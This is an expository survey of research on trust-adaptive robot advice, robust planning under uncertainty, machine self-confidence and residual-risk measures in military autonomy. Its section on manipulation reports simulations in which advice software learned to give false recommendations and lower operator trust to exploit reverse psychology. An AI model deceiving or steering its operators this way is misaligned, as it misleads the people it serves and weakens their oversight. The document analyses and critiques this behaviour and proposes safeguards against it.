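Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, varied how much of the evidence behind a robot's advice the operator saw, but did not change the advice itself. Participants searched 15 buildings per mission and chose light or heavy armour for each. The robot, which was right 70% of the time, recommended one or the other. The simplest display showed the robot's report and recommendation. A medium display added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had measured, and the fullest also included seven thermal images from inside the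 building.

The software estimates whether the participant's trust and workload are each high or low. It infers trust from whether she followed the last recommendation, and workload from how long she took to answer. An answer in less than about 1.2 seconds suggests a low workload. The policy then chooses a display based on these estimates, the current recommendation, and whether the previous recommendation was right.

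Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 online participants. "Trust" in the fitted model is almost the same as compliance, because people in the "high trust" state accept 98% of recommendations and people in the "low trust" state reject more than 99%.

More information did not always increase trust. In most situations, thermal images were the display most likely to move participants from high trust to low, because the images helped them notice the robot's wrong advice. The robot was wrong 30% of the time, so this drop made their trust better calibrated.

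The extra evidence was useful because of the task's time penalties. Searching in heavy armour took 7 seconds. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds if the building was empty and 23 if it wasn't, since an injury added 20 seconds. Light armour therefore saved time on average only if the chance of meeting gunmen was below 20%. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and after the robot recommended light armour the chance was still 30%. A participant who knew this and saw only the recommendation should have ignored it and worn heavy armour every time. To benefit from light armour, she needed evidence that identified the safer buildings.

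Akash and colleagues tested three adaptive policies with another 197 participants. The policies differed in how they weighted time lost through a poor choice of armour against time spent deciding. One weighted the two equally and never showed the thermal images, because people took too long to examine them. The other two treated each second lost through a poor choice as equal to about 10 and 19 seconds of deciding, respectively, and showed the images when the participant was very likely to be in the high-trust state.

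All three policies fell between the simplest and fullest displays in both decision quality and response time. The version with a ratio of 10 led to better decisions than a fixed medium display, but participants took longer. Designers can thus use the weight to choose how to balance speed against decision quality. The test doesn't show that estimating trust gives a better trade-off than chance, because it didn't compare the policy with one that showed the same mix of displays at random.

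The right weight also depends on the goal. Participants had to finish as fast as possible, so every lost second counts equally, which favours the policy that never shows the images. A heavier weight makes sense if an injury is worse than a 20-second delay, as it would be for a real soldier. But the weight also inflates the four seconds wasted by wearing heavy armour in an empty building. Raising the injury penalty itself would be more accurate and would let a commander see what the designer had assumed.

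Akash and colleagues fitted their model to missions in which the display never changed, but the adaptive policies sometimes switched it from one building to the next. The researchers acknowledge that switching displays may itself affect trust and workload, and suggest refitting the model with data that includes these switches.

### When the policy learns to manipulate

Withholding evidence can also influence the operator. When the robot recommended heavy armour and its previous recommendation had been right, the equal-weight policy showed only the recommendation to a trusting participant with a low workload. This display was the most likely to keep her trust high.

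A policy can also learn to give false advice. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a search of 15 sites in which software advised a person whether to wear heavy protective gear that slowed the search. The software's reward counted only injuries and time. In one version, the software assumed that a person who distrusted it would do the opposite of what it advised.

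Suppose the operator's trust is 0.33 and the software classifies a site as safe, so the goal is for her to go without the gear. She does so 33% of the time if the software honestly advises against the gear, and 67% of the time if it recommends the gear. The best policy under these assumptions is therefore to give false advice. When trust was near the middle of the scale, the policy tended to lower it, because a failure moved trust faster than a success and an operator who reliably did the opposite was as useful as one who complied.

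The false advice came from a reward that counted only the mission, combined with the assumption about distrustful people. No one had rewarded this software for deception or compliance. Rewarding compliance directly would create a different problem, because the policy would learn to recommend whatever the operator already wanted to do. In the town search, when a building has a 50% threat, the operator with a health weight of 0.6 accepts advice to send in the robot 71% of the time and advice to go in without it 89% of the time.

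Guo and colleagues tried adding a bonus for advice that turned out to be right, since this increases trust. The bonus is largest at the first site and shrinks to almost nothing by the last. These results are for an accurate robot and a person whose initial trust is 0.33:

| Assumed response to distrust | Actual response to distrust | Trust bonus | Mission loss | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
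| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | No | 768 | 0.22 |
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | Yes | 833 | 0.35 |
| Does the opposite | Uses own judgement | No | 809 | 0.22 |
| Does the opposite | Uses own judgement | Yes | 763 | 0.35 |
| Uses own judgement | Uses own judgement | No | 711 | 0.48 |

If distrustful people do the opposite of what the software advises, false advice reduces the loss, and the bonus cancels some of that gain. If they use their own judgement, software built on the wrong assumption loses 14% more than software built on the right one, and the bonus recovers about half of the difference. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but their own results are all simulated. A designer without data on the actual operators has good reason to assume that they will use their own judgement, because the simulated policy did not manipulate anyone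 under that assumption.

Bhat and Shi's acceptance formula makes the same assumption. In the 12-student study, Bhat and colleagues claim that the formula removes the manipulation problem without a trust bonus, as long as the person's values match the software's. This condition matters because software with different values might build trust at easy buildings and then use that trust to steer the operator at a disputed one.

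A trust bonus can distort advice. In the earlier example of the cautious operator at a building with a 30% chance of a threat, sending the robot carries a penalty of 0.20. Going in unprotected carries an expected penalty of 0.24, because an injury counts as 0.8. Advice to go in unprotected will look right 70% of the time, compared with 30% for advice to send the robot. If she follows whatever the software recommends, a bonus of just over 0.1 each time its advice looks right is enough to make it recommend the more dangerous option.

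### Limiting what the policy gives up for trust

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a way to set the size of the bonus.

1. The designer gives every level of trust a score.
2. After each site, the software receives the score of the new level, slightly discounted, minus the score of the old one.
3. Over the whole mission the intermediate scores cancel out, which leaves the discounted final score minus the initial score.

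The software therefore can't repeatedly collect the bonus by damaging trust and rebuilding it. The designer can also cap how much mission performance the software gives up by limiting the range of possible final scores. If future rewards lose 10% of their value at each site, a cap of 30 on a 15-site mission allows the final scores to differ by up to about 146.

In simulations, Guo and colleagues kept the assumption that distrustful people do the opposite of what the software advises. With a cap of zero, the software gave false advice whenever trust was below the middle of the scale. It gave honest advice in more cases with a cap of 30, and in most cases with a cap of 300. Meeting a threat without protective gear carried a penalty of 110, so the highest cap would permit a loss nearly equal to three such encounters, though the loss may be smaller in practice.

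This guarantee covers lost performance but not honesty, and it holds only if the model of the operator is right. A simpler rule would allow the software to recommend only actions it rates as best for the current building. Designers would not have to decide how much performance to give up for honesty, and testers could check compliance by comparing each recommendation with the software's estimates. The policy could still use its estimate of the operator's trust to choose how much evidence to display.

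### Aiming for enough trust

Operators can trust a system too much, so even an honest policy should not raise trust without limit. Guo and colleagues' 2023 method can reward movement towards a target level of trust, which the designer needs to choose.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that the aim should be sufficient trust, and that how much is sufficient changes during a mission. They call this "trust satisficing", after the economists' term for choosing an option that is good enough. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little trust, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians may need more trust than its operator will give it.

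Under the acceptance formula, the trust required depends heavily on what the operator knows about the threat. Suppose a building has a 50% threat and the designer wants the operator with a health weight of 0.8 to accept the robot 90% of the time. If she knows the threat is 50%, a trust of 0.16 is enough, because she would probably send the robot anyway. If her information is out of date and she thinks the threat is 10%, the required trust is 0.87. Showing her the new drone scan would remove most of the need for trust, and would probably be faster than building trust.

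When trust is too low for a task, Webb and Hunt suggest the robot can try to repair it, for instance with an explanation or a run of successes. When trust is too high, a timely warning about the robot's limits can lower it. People can also take more control, which reduces the trust the task requires. This is useful when a mission changes suddenly, because an operator can take over steering a drone much faster than she can learn to trust it.

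Such a policy depends on estimating trust while people are working. In Bhat and Shi's experiments, participants rated their trust after every building while the mission clock was stopped. Webb and Hunt rule out such pop-up questions in real high-risk missions and look for signs of trust in behaviour instead. In an experiment with 22 participants, each working with two robots, they found that changes in trust correlated with how closely a participant's movements were synchronised with those of the robot that participant used most. After a deliberate break in communications, one participant said that no trust remains once it has been broken.

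Movement is an uncertain guide to trust, however, because a participant may fall out of step with a robot due to rubble, fatigue or a change of task. A sample of twenty-two people is also too small to establish how much synchrony indicates sufficient trust. Webb and Hunt present a framework that combines several such signals, but they have not tested it as a whole. Until someone does, designers could define the required level of trust by behaviour, such as the share of planted errors that operators accept.

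### When the operator's preferences are mistaken

An adaptive policy evaluates its advice using the operator's values. In their 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues question whether those values are always best for the team's task. Suppose the commander wants a health weight of 0.8 but the operator behaves as if it were 0.6. If threat probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and the operator follows every recommendation, the results over 40 buildings are as follows.

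| | Advice based on the commander's weight | Advice based on the operator's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Threat above which the robot goes ahead | 25% | 67% |
| Buildings where the robot goes ahead | 30 | 13 |
| Time spent deploying it | 7.5 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Expected unprotected encounters with gunmen | 1.3 | 8.9 |

Adapting to the operator saves about four minutes but leads to between seven and eight more unprotected encounters. The operator may be quite satisfied with the advice, and her trust could rise throughout the mission. Bhat and Shi's performance scores would not reveal the problem, because the scores weighted health and time by each participant's own stated preferences.

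The software's response should depend on why the operator disagrees. If she has misread the threat, the software should show her the correct figure. If she pressed the wrong key, it should give that choice little weight. Bhat and Shi cite simulations by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which people did better with a robot that acted on its estimate of their preferences than with one that obeyed every irrational order. The town-search software can allow for slips by assuming a lower κ. With a κ of 3 instead of 10, the refusal described earlier would raise the probability of a health weight of 0.6 to 62% instead of 86%.

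If the operator understands the threat but values time more than the commander does, more data on her choices can't show who is right. The commander may have set the weight for a different mission, or the operator may be taking risks with someone else's life. Webb and Hunt leave such judgements to people, including commanders, political leaders and the team on the ground. They think a robot that faces a morally difficult choice should pass it to a person.

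Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between full adaptation and none, but they have not tested one. A commander could, for example, let the software adapt the health weight to the operator between 0.75 and 0.85, so that it would start recommending the robot at a threat between 18% and 33%. If the operator's choices implied a weight outside that range, the software would keep its advice within the limits and report the disagreement to her and the commander. The limits would probably reduce her trust. In the 24-student experiment, software that learned people's weights without adopting them earned little more trust than software that learned nothing, so the commander should expect some operators to refuse its advice more often.

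## Planning when sensors, models or opponents are uncertain

The town-search software assumed that the drone's threat figures were correct, so if the drone reported a threat of 50%, the software assumed that half of such buildings contained gunmen. In war, these figures may be wrong. A road that looks 5% dangerous may be 30% dangerous because the intelligence is old or an opponent has made the road look safe.

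### Four kinds of uncertainty

Planning software for an uncrewed vehicle that carries supplies past enemy patrols has to handle four kinds of uncertainty, and each needs a different remedy.

| Kind | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | A roadside sensor reports a patrol when a deer walks past | More readings or a better sensor |
| Hidden facts | A patrol is waiting behind a ridge that no sensor covers | Looking from elsewhere, or using indirect evidence |
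| Wrong models | Patrols pass twice as often as the software's figures suggest | Planning for several possible models |
| Opponents who adapt | The enemy notices which road the vehicle uses and moves a patrol there | Varying the route |

A planner with a wrong model faces model uncertainty, meaning that the true probabilities are unknown. This differs from ordinary chance, as when a patrol is known to watch a road 5% of the time and the vehicle runs a risk of known size.

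More data can make a system's estimates worse if its designer mistakes one kind of uncertainty for another. For example, software might treat a silent sensor as evidence that the road is clear when patrols have found the sensor and now walk around it. With each quiet hour, the software would then assign a higher probability to the road being clear, even though it isn't.

### Planning over beliefs

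Designers can handle both noisy sensors and hidden facts in a single model called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the type used to choose sonar views in an earlier section. The system keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It updates this belief after every action and sensor reading, then uses it to choose the next action.

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an uncrewed vehicle that leads a convoy through a road network while a pursuer hunts for it. Sensors beside some roads report on the pursuer intermittently and sometimes raise false alarms. The vehicle can spend time locating the pursuer first, or head straight for the exit and risk capture.

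Suppose the software estimates a 20% chance that the pursuer is on the north road. A sensor there detects him 80% of the time if he is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the probability to 67%, and silence lowers it to 5%. The pursuer keeps moving, so without new readings the probability gradually spreads over the neighbouring roads.

The software can also calculate how a future sensor reading would change its belief, so it can estimate the value of a reading before taking it. In the convoy example, the vehicle loses 1 point per time step, gains 1,000 for reaching the exit and loses 1,000 if the pursuer catches it. If capture ends the mission, success and failure are 2,000 points apart. A 20-step detour past more sensors is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of capture by more than one percentage point.

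*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which a doughnut truck avoids a motorcycle gang and loses 100 points per step. A 20-step detour would lose 2,000 points, as much as the truck could gain by turning certain capture into certain escape. The researchers say they chose these values arbitrarily, as an illustration. In a real system, the values would determine how much danger a convoy accepts to save time.

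Finding the best action for every possible belief about the situation usually takes too long, so many planners simulate possible futures from the current situation and choose the action that does best in those simulations. A longer search tends to give a better plan, but a pursuing opponent keeps moving while the planner searches.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

A POMDP still needs figures for how often the sensors err and how the pursuer moves. If those figures are wrong, the belief will be wrong too. Robust planning replaces the single model with a set of plausible models and chooses the action whose worst result across the set is the least bad.

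Suppose the supply vehicle has two routes, and the commander counts a detection as 100 minutes of delay. The penalty for a route is then its travel time in minutes plus 100 times the chance of detection.

| Route | Travel time | Estimated chance | Highest plausible chance | Cost using the estimate | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 5% | 30% | 15 | 40 |
| B | 16 minutes | 8% | 10% | 24 | 26 |

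A is better on the estimates, but B is better in the worst case. Both calculations are correct; the first compares average costs and the second compares the worst outcomes. Suppose A's true chance is either 5% or 30%, and B's is 8%. A then has the lower average cost unless the probability of the 30% figure is above 36%. A commander who always plans for the worst case is acting as if it were at least that likely, which he may not believe.

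The choice of route also depends on the penalty for detection. If a detection counted as less than 30 minutes, route A would be better even in the worst case. The upper limits on the chance of detection matter just as much. At a penalty of 100 minutes, route A would be better if its highest plausible chance of detection were below 16%. An analyst who adds a safety margin to every uncertain figure can therefore change which route is chosen without meaning to.

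Scouting can reduce this uncertainty. If a drone survey of A shows that the chance of detection there is at most 10%, A's worst-case cost falls to 20, below B's 26.

### Ruling out threats during a mission

*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to a collaborative combat aircraft. The aircraft watches a network of locations, each with a threat of unknown type. Depending on its type, a threat might run its radar continuously, switch it on intermittently, or only listen. For each type, the software has a model of what the aircraft would observe and how likely it would be to suffer an exposure, meaning that the threat detects or otherwise compromises it.

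1. At the start, every type is equally probable at every location.
2. The aircraft senses at its current location, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities for that location.
3. The software drops any type whose probability has fallen below a lower limit. If the probability of one type has risen above an upper limit, it drops all the others.
4. The software plans again and judges each action by the worst of the remaining types.
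5. The aircraft moves to a neighbouring location and repeats the process.

Choi and Li compared this adaptive planner in simulation with a fixed worst-case planner, which never drops a threat type, and a best-guess planner, which always acts on the most probable type. The score rewarded information and visits to neglected locations, and penalised exposures, movement and sensing. The table gives averages over 100 runs with 12 locations and three threat types.

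| | Adaptive | Best guess | Fixed worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Readings follow bell curves (2,000 steps)** | | | |
| Information collected | 5,882 | 6,780 | 1,488 |
| Exposures | 39 | 241 | 90 |
| Total score | 9,861 | −7,782 | 191 |
| **Readings less regular (3,000 steps)** | | | |
| Information collected | 7,335 | 8,415 | 3,210 |
| Exposures | 77 | 109 | 88 |
| Total score | 4,417 | −154 | −1,998 |

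With bell-curve readings, the best-guess planner collected 15% more information than the adaptive one but had six times as many exposures. The fixed worst-case planner had more than twice as many exposures as the adaptive one, even though it always used the sensing mode that was safest when the type was unknown. Each threat type had a different sensing mode that worked well against it, so a planner that identified the type could have fewer exposures and collect more information. Choi and Li acknowledge that their set-up rewards correct identification. The adaptive planner's advantage would be smaller against threats with no such weakness.

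The total scores also depend on the penalties. With less regular readings, each exposure carried an immediate penalty of 10 points, so the best-guess planner lost about 320 points for its 32 extra exposures but gained 1,080 from its extra information. The adaptive planner's higher total must therefore have come from other parts of the score, such as longer-lasting exposure penalties and the bonus for visiting neglected locations. A commander who cared only about information and immediate exposure might prefer the best-guess planner in that setting.

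Dropping types also saves computing time. The adaptive planner took 32 milliseconds per step, compared with 47 for the fixed worst-case planner and 22 for the best-guess one. In further tests on 13 networks with 9 to 40 locations, the adaptive planner had the highest total score every time. The number of steps it needed to identify every threat grew roughly in line with the number of locations.

However, the adaptive planner needed many looks to improve on the fixed worst-case planner. With bell-curve readings, the two planners had similar exposures until about step 500. Since the aircraft alternates between sensing and moving, that is about 21 looks per location. An aircraft that passes each air-defence site once or twice would get little of the benefit.

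### When the software drops the right threat

Choi and Li prove that the policy's true average performance is at least as high as the worst-case value the planner calculates, provided the true type remains in the set at every location. A single mission can still fall below that value, because the guarantee covers only the average. The guarantee is also less likely to apply in larger networks. If each location independently has a 99% chance of keeping the true type, the chance that every location keeps it is 89% for the network's 12 locations and 67% for a larger network of 40.

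The set of possible types at each location can only shrink, so the planner can't recover a type it has wrongly dropped. An opponent could exploit this by keeping its radar off until the software rules out an ambush, then switching it on. Suppose a site is equally likely to be harmless or an ambush, and the software's model makes a quiet reading three times as likely from a harmless site. After five quiet readings, the odds are 243 to 1 that the site is harmless. If the upper limit is 99%, the software then drops the ambush.

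Choi and Li did not test such an opponent. Their threats don't choose actions, every threat belongs to a type on the planner's list, and each location keeps the same type for the whole mission. If the true type is missing from the list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed types. If the list has two equally likely types, a reading with one chance in 1,000 under the first and one in 10,000 under the second makes the first 91% probable, even though the reading is strong evidence that neither is right. A designer could add a check for readings that are improbable under every listed type. When it found them, the software would stop dropping types and alert the operator.

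The method counts exposures when it calculates penalties, but it updates the type probabilities only from sensor readings. A location where the aircraft has three exposures in a row is probably not harmless, and an improved version could take that into account.

### When scouting increases the danger

An enemy can detect the signal from a radar that is searching for it, and a drone circling over a road reveals that its operators are interested in the road. Choi and Li assume in their model that exposures occur only when the aircraft is sensing. They made the aircraft move after each look because staying in one place increases the risk.

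Suppose scouting route A takes the supply vehicle three minutes and adds two percentage points to the chance of detection, for a total penalty of 5. If the scout finds that A's chance of detection is at most 10%, the worst-case penalty for the mission is 25, only slightly better than the 26 for taking B straight away. If the scout can't rule out 30%, the vehicle takes B after all, for a penalty of 31. Scouting is worthwhile on average only if there is more than an 83% chance that the scout will confirm the 10% limit.

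If a planner also assumed the worst about what a scout would find, it would never send one, because the worst finding always adds to the cost. Choi and Li's planner avoids this problem only because it doesn't value learning at all. It treats the current sets of threat types as fixed while it computes a policy, so it learns only from looks it makes for other reasons. A POMDP planner can account for the value of learning in advance, but only if it has good figures for how the threats behave.

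*Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes a system from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory that sends scouts where they are likely to be most useful. In its example, a relief convoy must cross an earthquake-damaged area. One program proposes routes, another identifies the places that add most to the uncertainty about them, and air and ground scouts survey those places within a time limit.

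The system divides the map into square cells. For each cell, it stores a Beta distribution, the type of curve that described trust in the previous section, for the probability that a vehicle can cross safely. Two cells can have the same average probability but different amounts of evidence behind it. A cell with parameters of 9 and 1 has an average of 90% and a typical error of about nine percentage points. Parameters of 90 and 10 give the same average, but the typical error falls to three points. The scout earns a reward for reducing the variance, the square of this error, so it tends to visit the less certain cell.

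Reducing variance doesn't always help with the decision, although it is a convenient goal. If the chance of detection on route A were somewhere between 20% and 60%, a scout could remove much of that uncertainty, but A's penalty would still be at least 30 and B's at most 26, so B would remain the better route. A better reward would count only information that might change the route.

The system estimates a route's safety by multiplying the probabilities that each of its cells is safe, as if they were independent. Twenty cells that are each 99% safe give a route that is 82% safe. But if the only danger were a flood that would block all twenty together, the route would be 99% safe. Enemy patrols could also link the risks in different cells, because a patrol that spots the convoy in one cell can warn another patrol further along.

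The scout's reward, as Bush and Wang describe it, does not penalize attracting attention, which is reasonable after an earthquake. In war, scouts that visit only the cells on the planned routes could show the enemy where the convoy is going, so a military version would need some scouts to search elsewhere.

### Opponents who adapt

An opponent who learns how the planner chooses can prepare for its choice. Suppose the opponent can place its one patrol on either of two routes. The chance of detection is 30% on the patrolled route and 5% on the other.

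| Vehicle's route | Cost if the patrol is on A | Cost if the patrol is on B |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40 | 15 |
| Always B | 21 | 46 |
| A or B at random, half the time each | 30.5 | 30.5 |

If the vehicle always takes A, the enemy will put the patrol there and the cost will be 40. If the vehicle chooses at random, the average cost is 30.5 wherever the patrol goes. Robust planning with a fixed set of models doesn't produce this random strategy if it considers only fixed routes, and the better fixed route has a worst-case cost of 40.

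Choosing routes at random may reduce the operator's trust, because she will see the vehicle take different routes in what look like identical conditions, and take the slower one on half the trips. The vehicle should therefore indicate to its operator that the variation is deliberate, and testers should judge its performance over many trips.

### Machine self-confidence

The operator also needs to know whether the plan is likely to succeed. Israelsen and colleagues define machine self-confidence as a system's perceived ability to achieve its goals, after allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its reasoning and execution. Their framework divides this into five questions:

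- How good are the likely outcomes, compared with the standard that the supervisor has set?
- How good is the planning program at this particular problem?
- How well do the system's models and data match the real world?
- Has the system understood what the user wants?
- How has it performed in similar situations before?

A supervisor who knows little about the doughnut truck's software could use the answers to decide whether to send the truck. The answers depend on what the supervisor counts as success. If the truck escapes the gang in 950 of 1,000 simulated trips but arrives within 20 minutes in only 700, its confidence should be 95% for a supervisor who cares only about escape, and at most 70% for one who also needs it to arrive on time.

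In tests with simulated vehicles, Israelsen and colleagues varied the planning program, its settings and the surroundings, and found that their measure of the program's quality behaved as they intended. In their 2025 paper, they report similar results for the measures of outcomes and program quality, the only two of the five for which they had worked out detailed methods. These tests show that the calculations work in simulation, but the researchers leave the question of whether they help supervisors make better decisions to separate studies with human participants.

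Of the three measures still to be developed, the one for how well the models match the real world is probably the most important in war. All 1,000 simulated trips use the same model of the gang, so if the gang behaves differently, the 95% that the truck reports will be wrong. Comparing predictions with events can reveal such an error, although the enemy may detect a vehicle several times before the error becomes clear. For example, if the supply vehicle's predicted chance of detection is 5% per trip and the enemy detects it three times in ten trips, the prediction is probably wrong, because three or more detections would happen only about 1% of the time if the figure were right.

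### Confidence from language models

A stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that decisions given a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of three language models: Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-A22B. Each model received ten descriptions of faults, mostly on space missions but also in a group of underwater mine-clearing vehicles. For each fault, the model chose an action from a list and stated its confidence.

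The models chose correctly in 80%, 50% and 60% of the scenarios, respectively. Their average confidence was 0.84 when they were right and 0.82 when they were wrong. The paper gives the same two averages for all three models, which suggests they are pooled. If so, the models' overall average confidence was about 83%, while their accuracy was about 63%.

A difference of 0.02 is too small to help the operator. Under the asking rule described earlier, the system refers a contact to her when its chance of error is high. With confidence figures like these, it would refer right and wrong decisions to her at nearly the same rate. Asking the same model several times wouldn't help much either, because at the lower randomness setting the models gave the same answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it was right.

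de Curtò and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote among answers. A vote between different models can still fail when they share an error. In one scenario, the clocks on a group of tiny spacecraft had drifted, and the correct action was to tolerate the drift because a correction would take too much time from the scientific work. Llama and Qwen both chose to correct the clocks, with a confidence of 0.92, and would have outvoted a correct third model.

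The test was so small that each scenario accounted for ten percentage points of a model's accuracy. A rule that always chose the most cautious action scored 0%, which suggests that the scenarios penalised caution more than a typical mission would. The average response time of 1.96 seconds came from an online service, so it doesn't show how fast the models would run on a spacecraft or a vehicle. Newer models may report their confidence more accurately, but a navy would have to check this on its own missions before using the confidence figures to decide what an operator sees.

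### Learned policies outside their training conditions

A learned policy can help when nobody can write a good rule by hand, or when the calculation would take too long during the mission. Bush and Wang's scouts start with an approximate policy worked out in simulation and improve it in flight as far as their computing time allows. Most of the slow work is therefore finished before the mission starts, but the quality of that work depends on the conditions in the simulation.

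Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when those conditions change. In their hypothetical mission, a small drone enters a compound to confirm that a wanted person is inside. It trains beforehand in a replica built from a leaked blueprint. The drone follows a chart of the mission's stages and moves to a new stage when its software reports an event, such as recognising a face.

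The experiments used two simpler tasks in simulated rooms. In one, the software agent had to press a button and then find a cookie that appeared in one of two rooms. In the other, it saw a symbol indicating which object to fetch. Nodari and Cerutti trained ten agents for each task with perfect event reports, then randomly altered some reports during testing.

| Share of reports altered | Success at finding the cookie | Success at fetching the right object |
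|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 30% | 61% | 97% |
| 50% | 45% | 93% |

The damage from altered reports depended heavily on the task, so a test on one mission doesn't reliably predict performance on another. The speed of successful searches was also a poor measure of the damage. With 30% of the reports altered, successful searches for the cookie took an average of 41 steps, compared with 36 without errors. Unsuccessful searches ran until the 500-step limit, and including them raises the average to about 219 steps.

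The table shows that random errors rarely made the agent fail at fetching the right object, but an opponent could probably do much more damage. Every failure came from reaching the wrong object. If an error changed the first report of the symbol, the agent pursued the wrong goal and failed even if all later reports were correct. Random errors seldom changed that first report in a harmful way, but an opponent who understood the task could target it, for example by showing the drone a false face or sign at the start of the mission.

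A drone that trains in a replica built from an informant's blueprint may learn the wrong layout if the informant was mistaken or the enemy has moved a wall. If the enemy leaked the blueprint on purpose, the training becomes part of the deception. More practice in the same replica would improve the drone's performance there without correcting errors in the blueprint.

Training with altered reports and several different floor plans might help, but Nodari and Cerutti trained every agent on error-free reports, so their results can't show by how much. The designer would also need to reserve some floor plans for testing. Testers playing the enemy should then choose which report to falsify and when, because an average over random errors obscures the few moments when one false report ruins the mission.

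## Setting limits on the risk that remains

Testers who play the enemy will find only some of these moments. Every system therefore enters service with some residual risk, the chance of harm that remains after all available precautions. Someone has to decide whether to accept that risk.

### Why some risk always remains

The mine-hunting vessel still missed 3.9 of every 1,000 mines under the best stopping rule. If a stretch of channel has two mines, the chance that the survey misses at least one is about 0.8%. Extra looks would lower that chance but never bring it to zero.

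The 0.8% figure also depends on its assumptions. If one contact in ten lies at a misleading angle, the true chance is about 19%, so a commander who accepted 0.8% would have unknowingly accepted a risk more than 20 times as large.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) note in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that it is hard to plan for every situation a system will meet, and that there is no settled way to check whether its stated operating conditions are the right ones. A designer can add a safety margin around those conditions or a warning at their limits, but the system may not detect that it has reached them. Operators add further risk when they follow advice they had no time to understand, or start ignoring the system altogether.

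Refusing a risk can also be dangerous. Larwood and colleagues based their example on a December 2023 incident in which an air traffic controller with a heavy and complex workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The controller's inaction added to the danger. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe a principle of Australian military doctrine that requires commanders to consider the risks of both action and inaction.

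A commander who has to accept a residual risk therefore needs to see it alongside the risk of the alternative. Another 14 hours of survey would cut the risk from 0.8% to about 0.2%. If the waiting ships faced a 1% chance of attack during those hours, waiting for the safer channel would increase the total risk.

### Average losses, probability caps and worst cases

A designer can minimise the average loss, cap the probability of a specified harm, or limit the average loss in the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). These methods can favour different plans.

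Suppose a risky plan has a 5% chance of losing 20 and otherwise loses nothing, while a steady plan always loses 2. The losses might be measured in vehicles, hours or points on a scale of harm.

| | Risky plan | Steady plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of losing 10 or more | 5% | 0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 20 | 2 |
| Average loss in the worst 10% of cases | 10 | 2 |
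| Average loss in the worst 50% of cases | 2 | 2 |

Minimising the average loss favours the risky plan. Designers sometimes cap the average amount of some harm, which turns a Markov decision process into a constrained one. But *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) points out that such a cap gives no guarantee about rare, large losses. A cap of 1 on the average loss would allow the risky plan and forbid the steady one.

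*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead caps the probability that the total loss exceeds a chosen level. If the named harm is a loss of 10 or more, a cap of 1% rules out the risky plan and a cap of 5% allows it. The cap doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds 10, so the risky plan would still pass at 5% if its rare loss were 2,000 instead of 20. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) makes the same criticism of loss thresholds in general, and uses CVaR partly because it simplifies the calculation.

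CVaR does depend on the size of the rare loss. In the worst 5% of cases, the risky plan loses 20 on average and the steady plan loses 2. A limit on CVaR also caps the chance of a loss above that limit. If the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is at most 10, the chance of losing more than 10 can't exceed 5%.

The result depends on what share of cases counts as the worst. A larger share includes more cases in which the risky plan loses nothing, so the two plans tie at 50%. When the share includes every case, CVaR becomes the ordinary average, as *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) notes. A CVaR reported without the share is therefore hard to interpret.

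Protecting against the worst cases can also increase total harm. If the losses in the table are lives, 100 missions would lead to 100 deaths on average under the risky plan and 200 under the steady plan. A limit on the worst cases makes most sense when one large loss, such as the sinking of a navy's last minesweeper, would do damage out of proportion to its size.

Some planning software combines the average with the worst cases. *RCSP* (2026) describes software for a robot navigating among moving obstacles. It tests each possible velocity against many simulated futures, then scores it by its average progress minus a weighted penalty for the average risk in the worst share of futures. This helps the robot avoid a move that looks acceptable on average but leads to a collision in a few futures. In the example above, adding the worst-5% average to the ordinary average with a weight of just 0.06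 is enough to make the steady plan better. Because such a small weight can reverse the choice, a designer should be able to defend it.

### From one decision to a whole mission

Limiting the risk of each decision can still leave a much higher risk over a whole mission. If a vehicle makes 20 trips and each carries an independent 5% chance of a serious loss, the chance of at least one such loss is 64%. Keeping the chance over all 20 trips at 5% requires a limit of about 0.26% per trip.

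Worst-case averages have a similar problem. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) proposes limiting CVaR at each step, but warns that this may underestimate the risk of the whole mission when losses tend to occur together. For example, a mission might consist of 20 trips under the risky plan, each with an average loss of 20 in its worst 5% of cases. If the losses are independent, the worst 5% of missions lose about 68 on average. If a single alert patrol causes a loss on every trip or on none, they lose 400.

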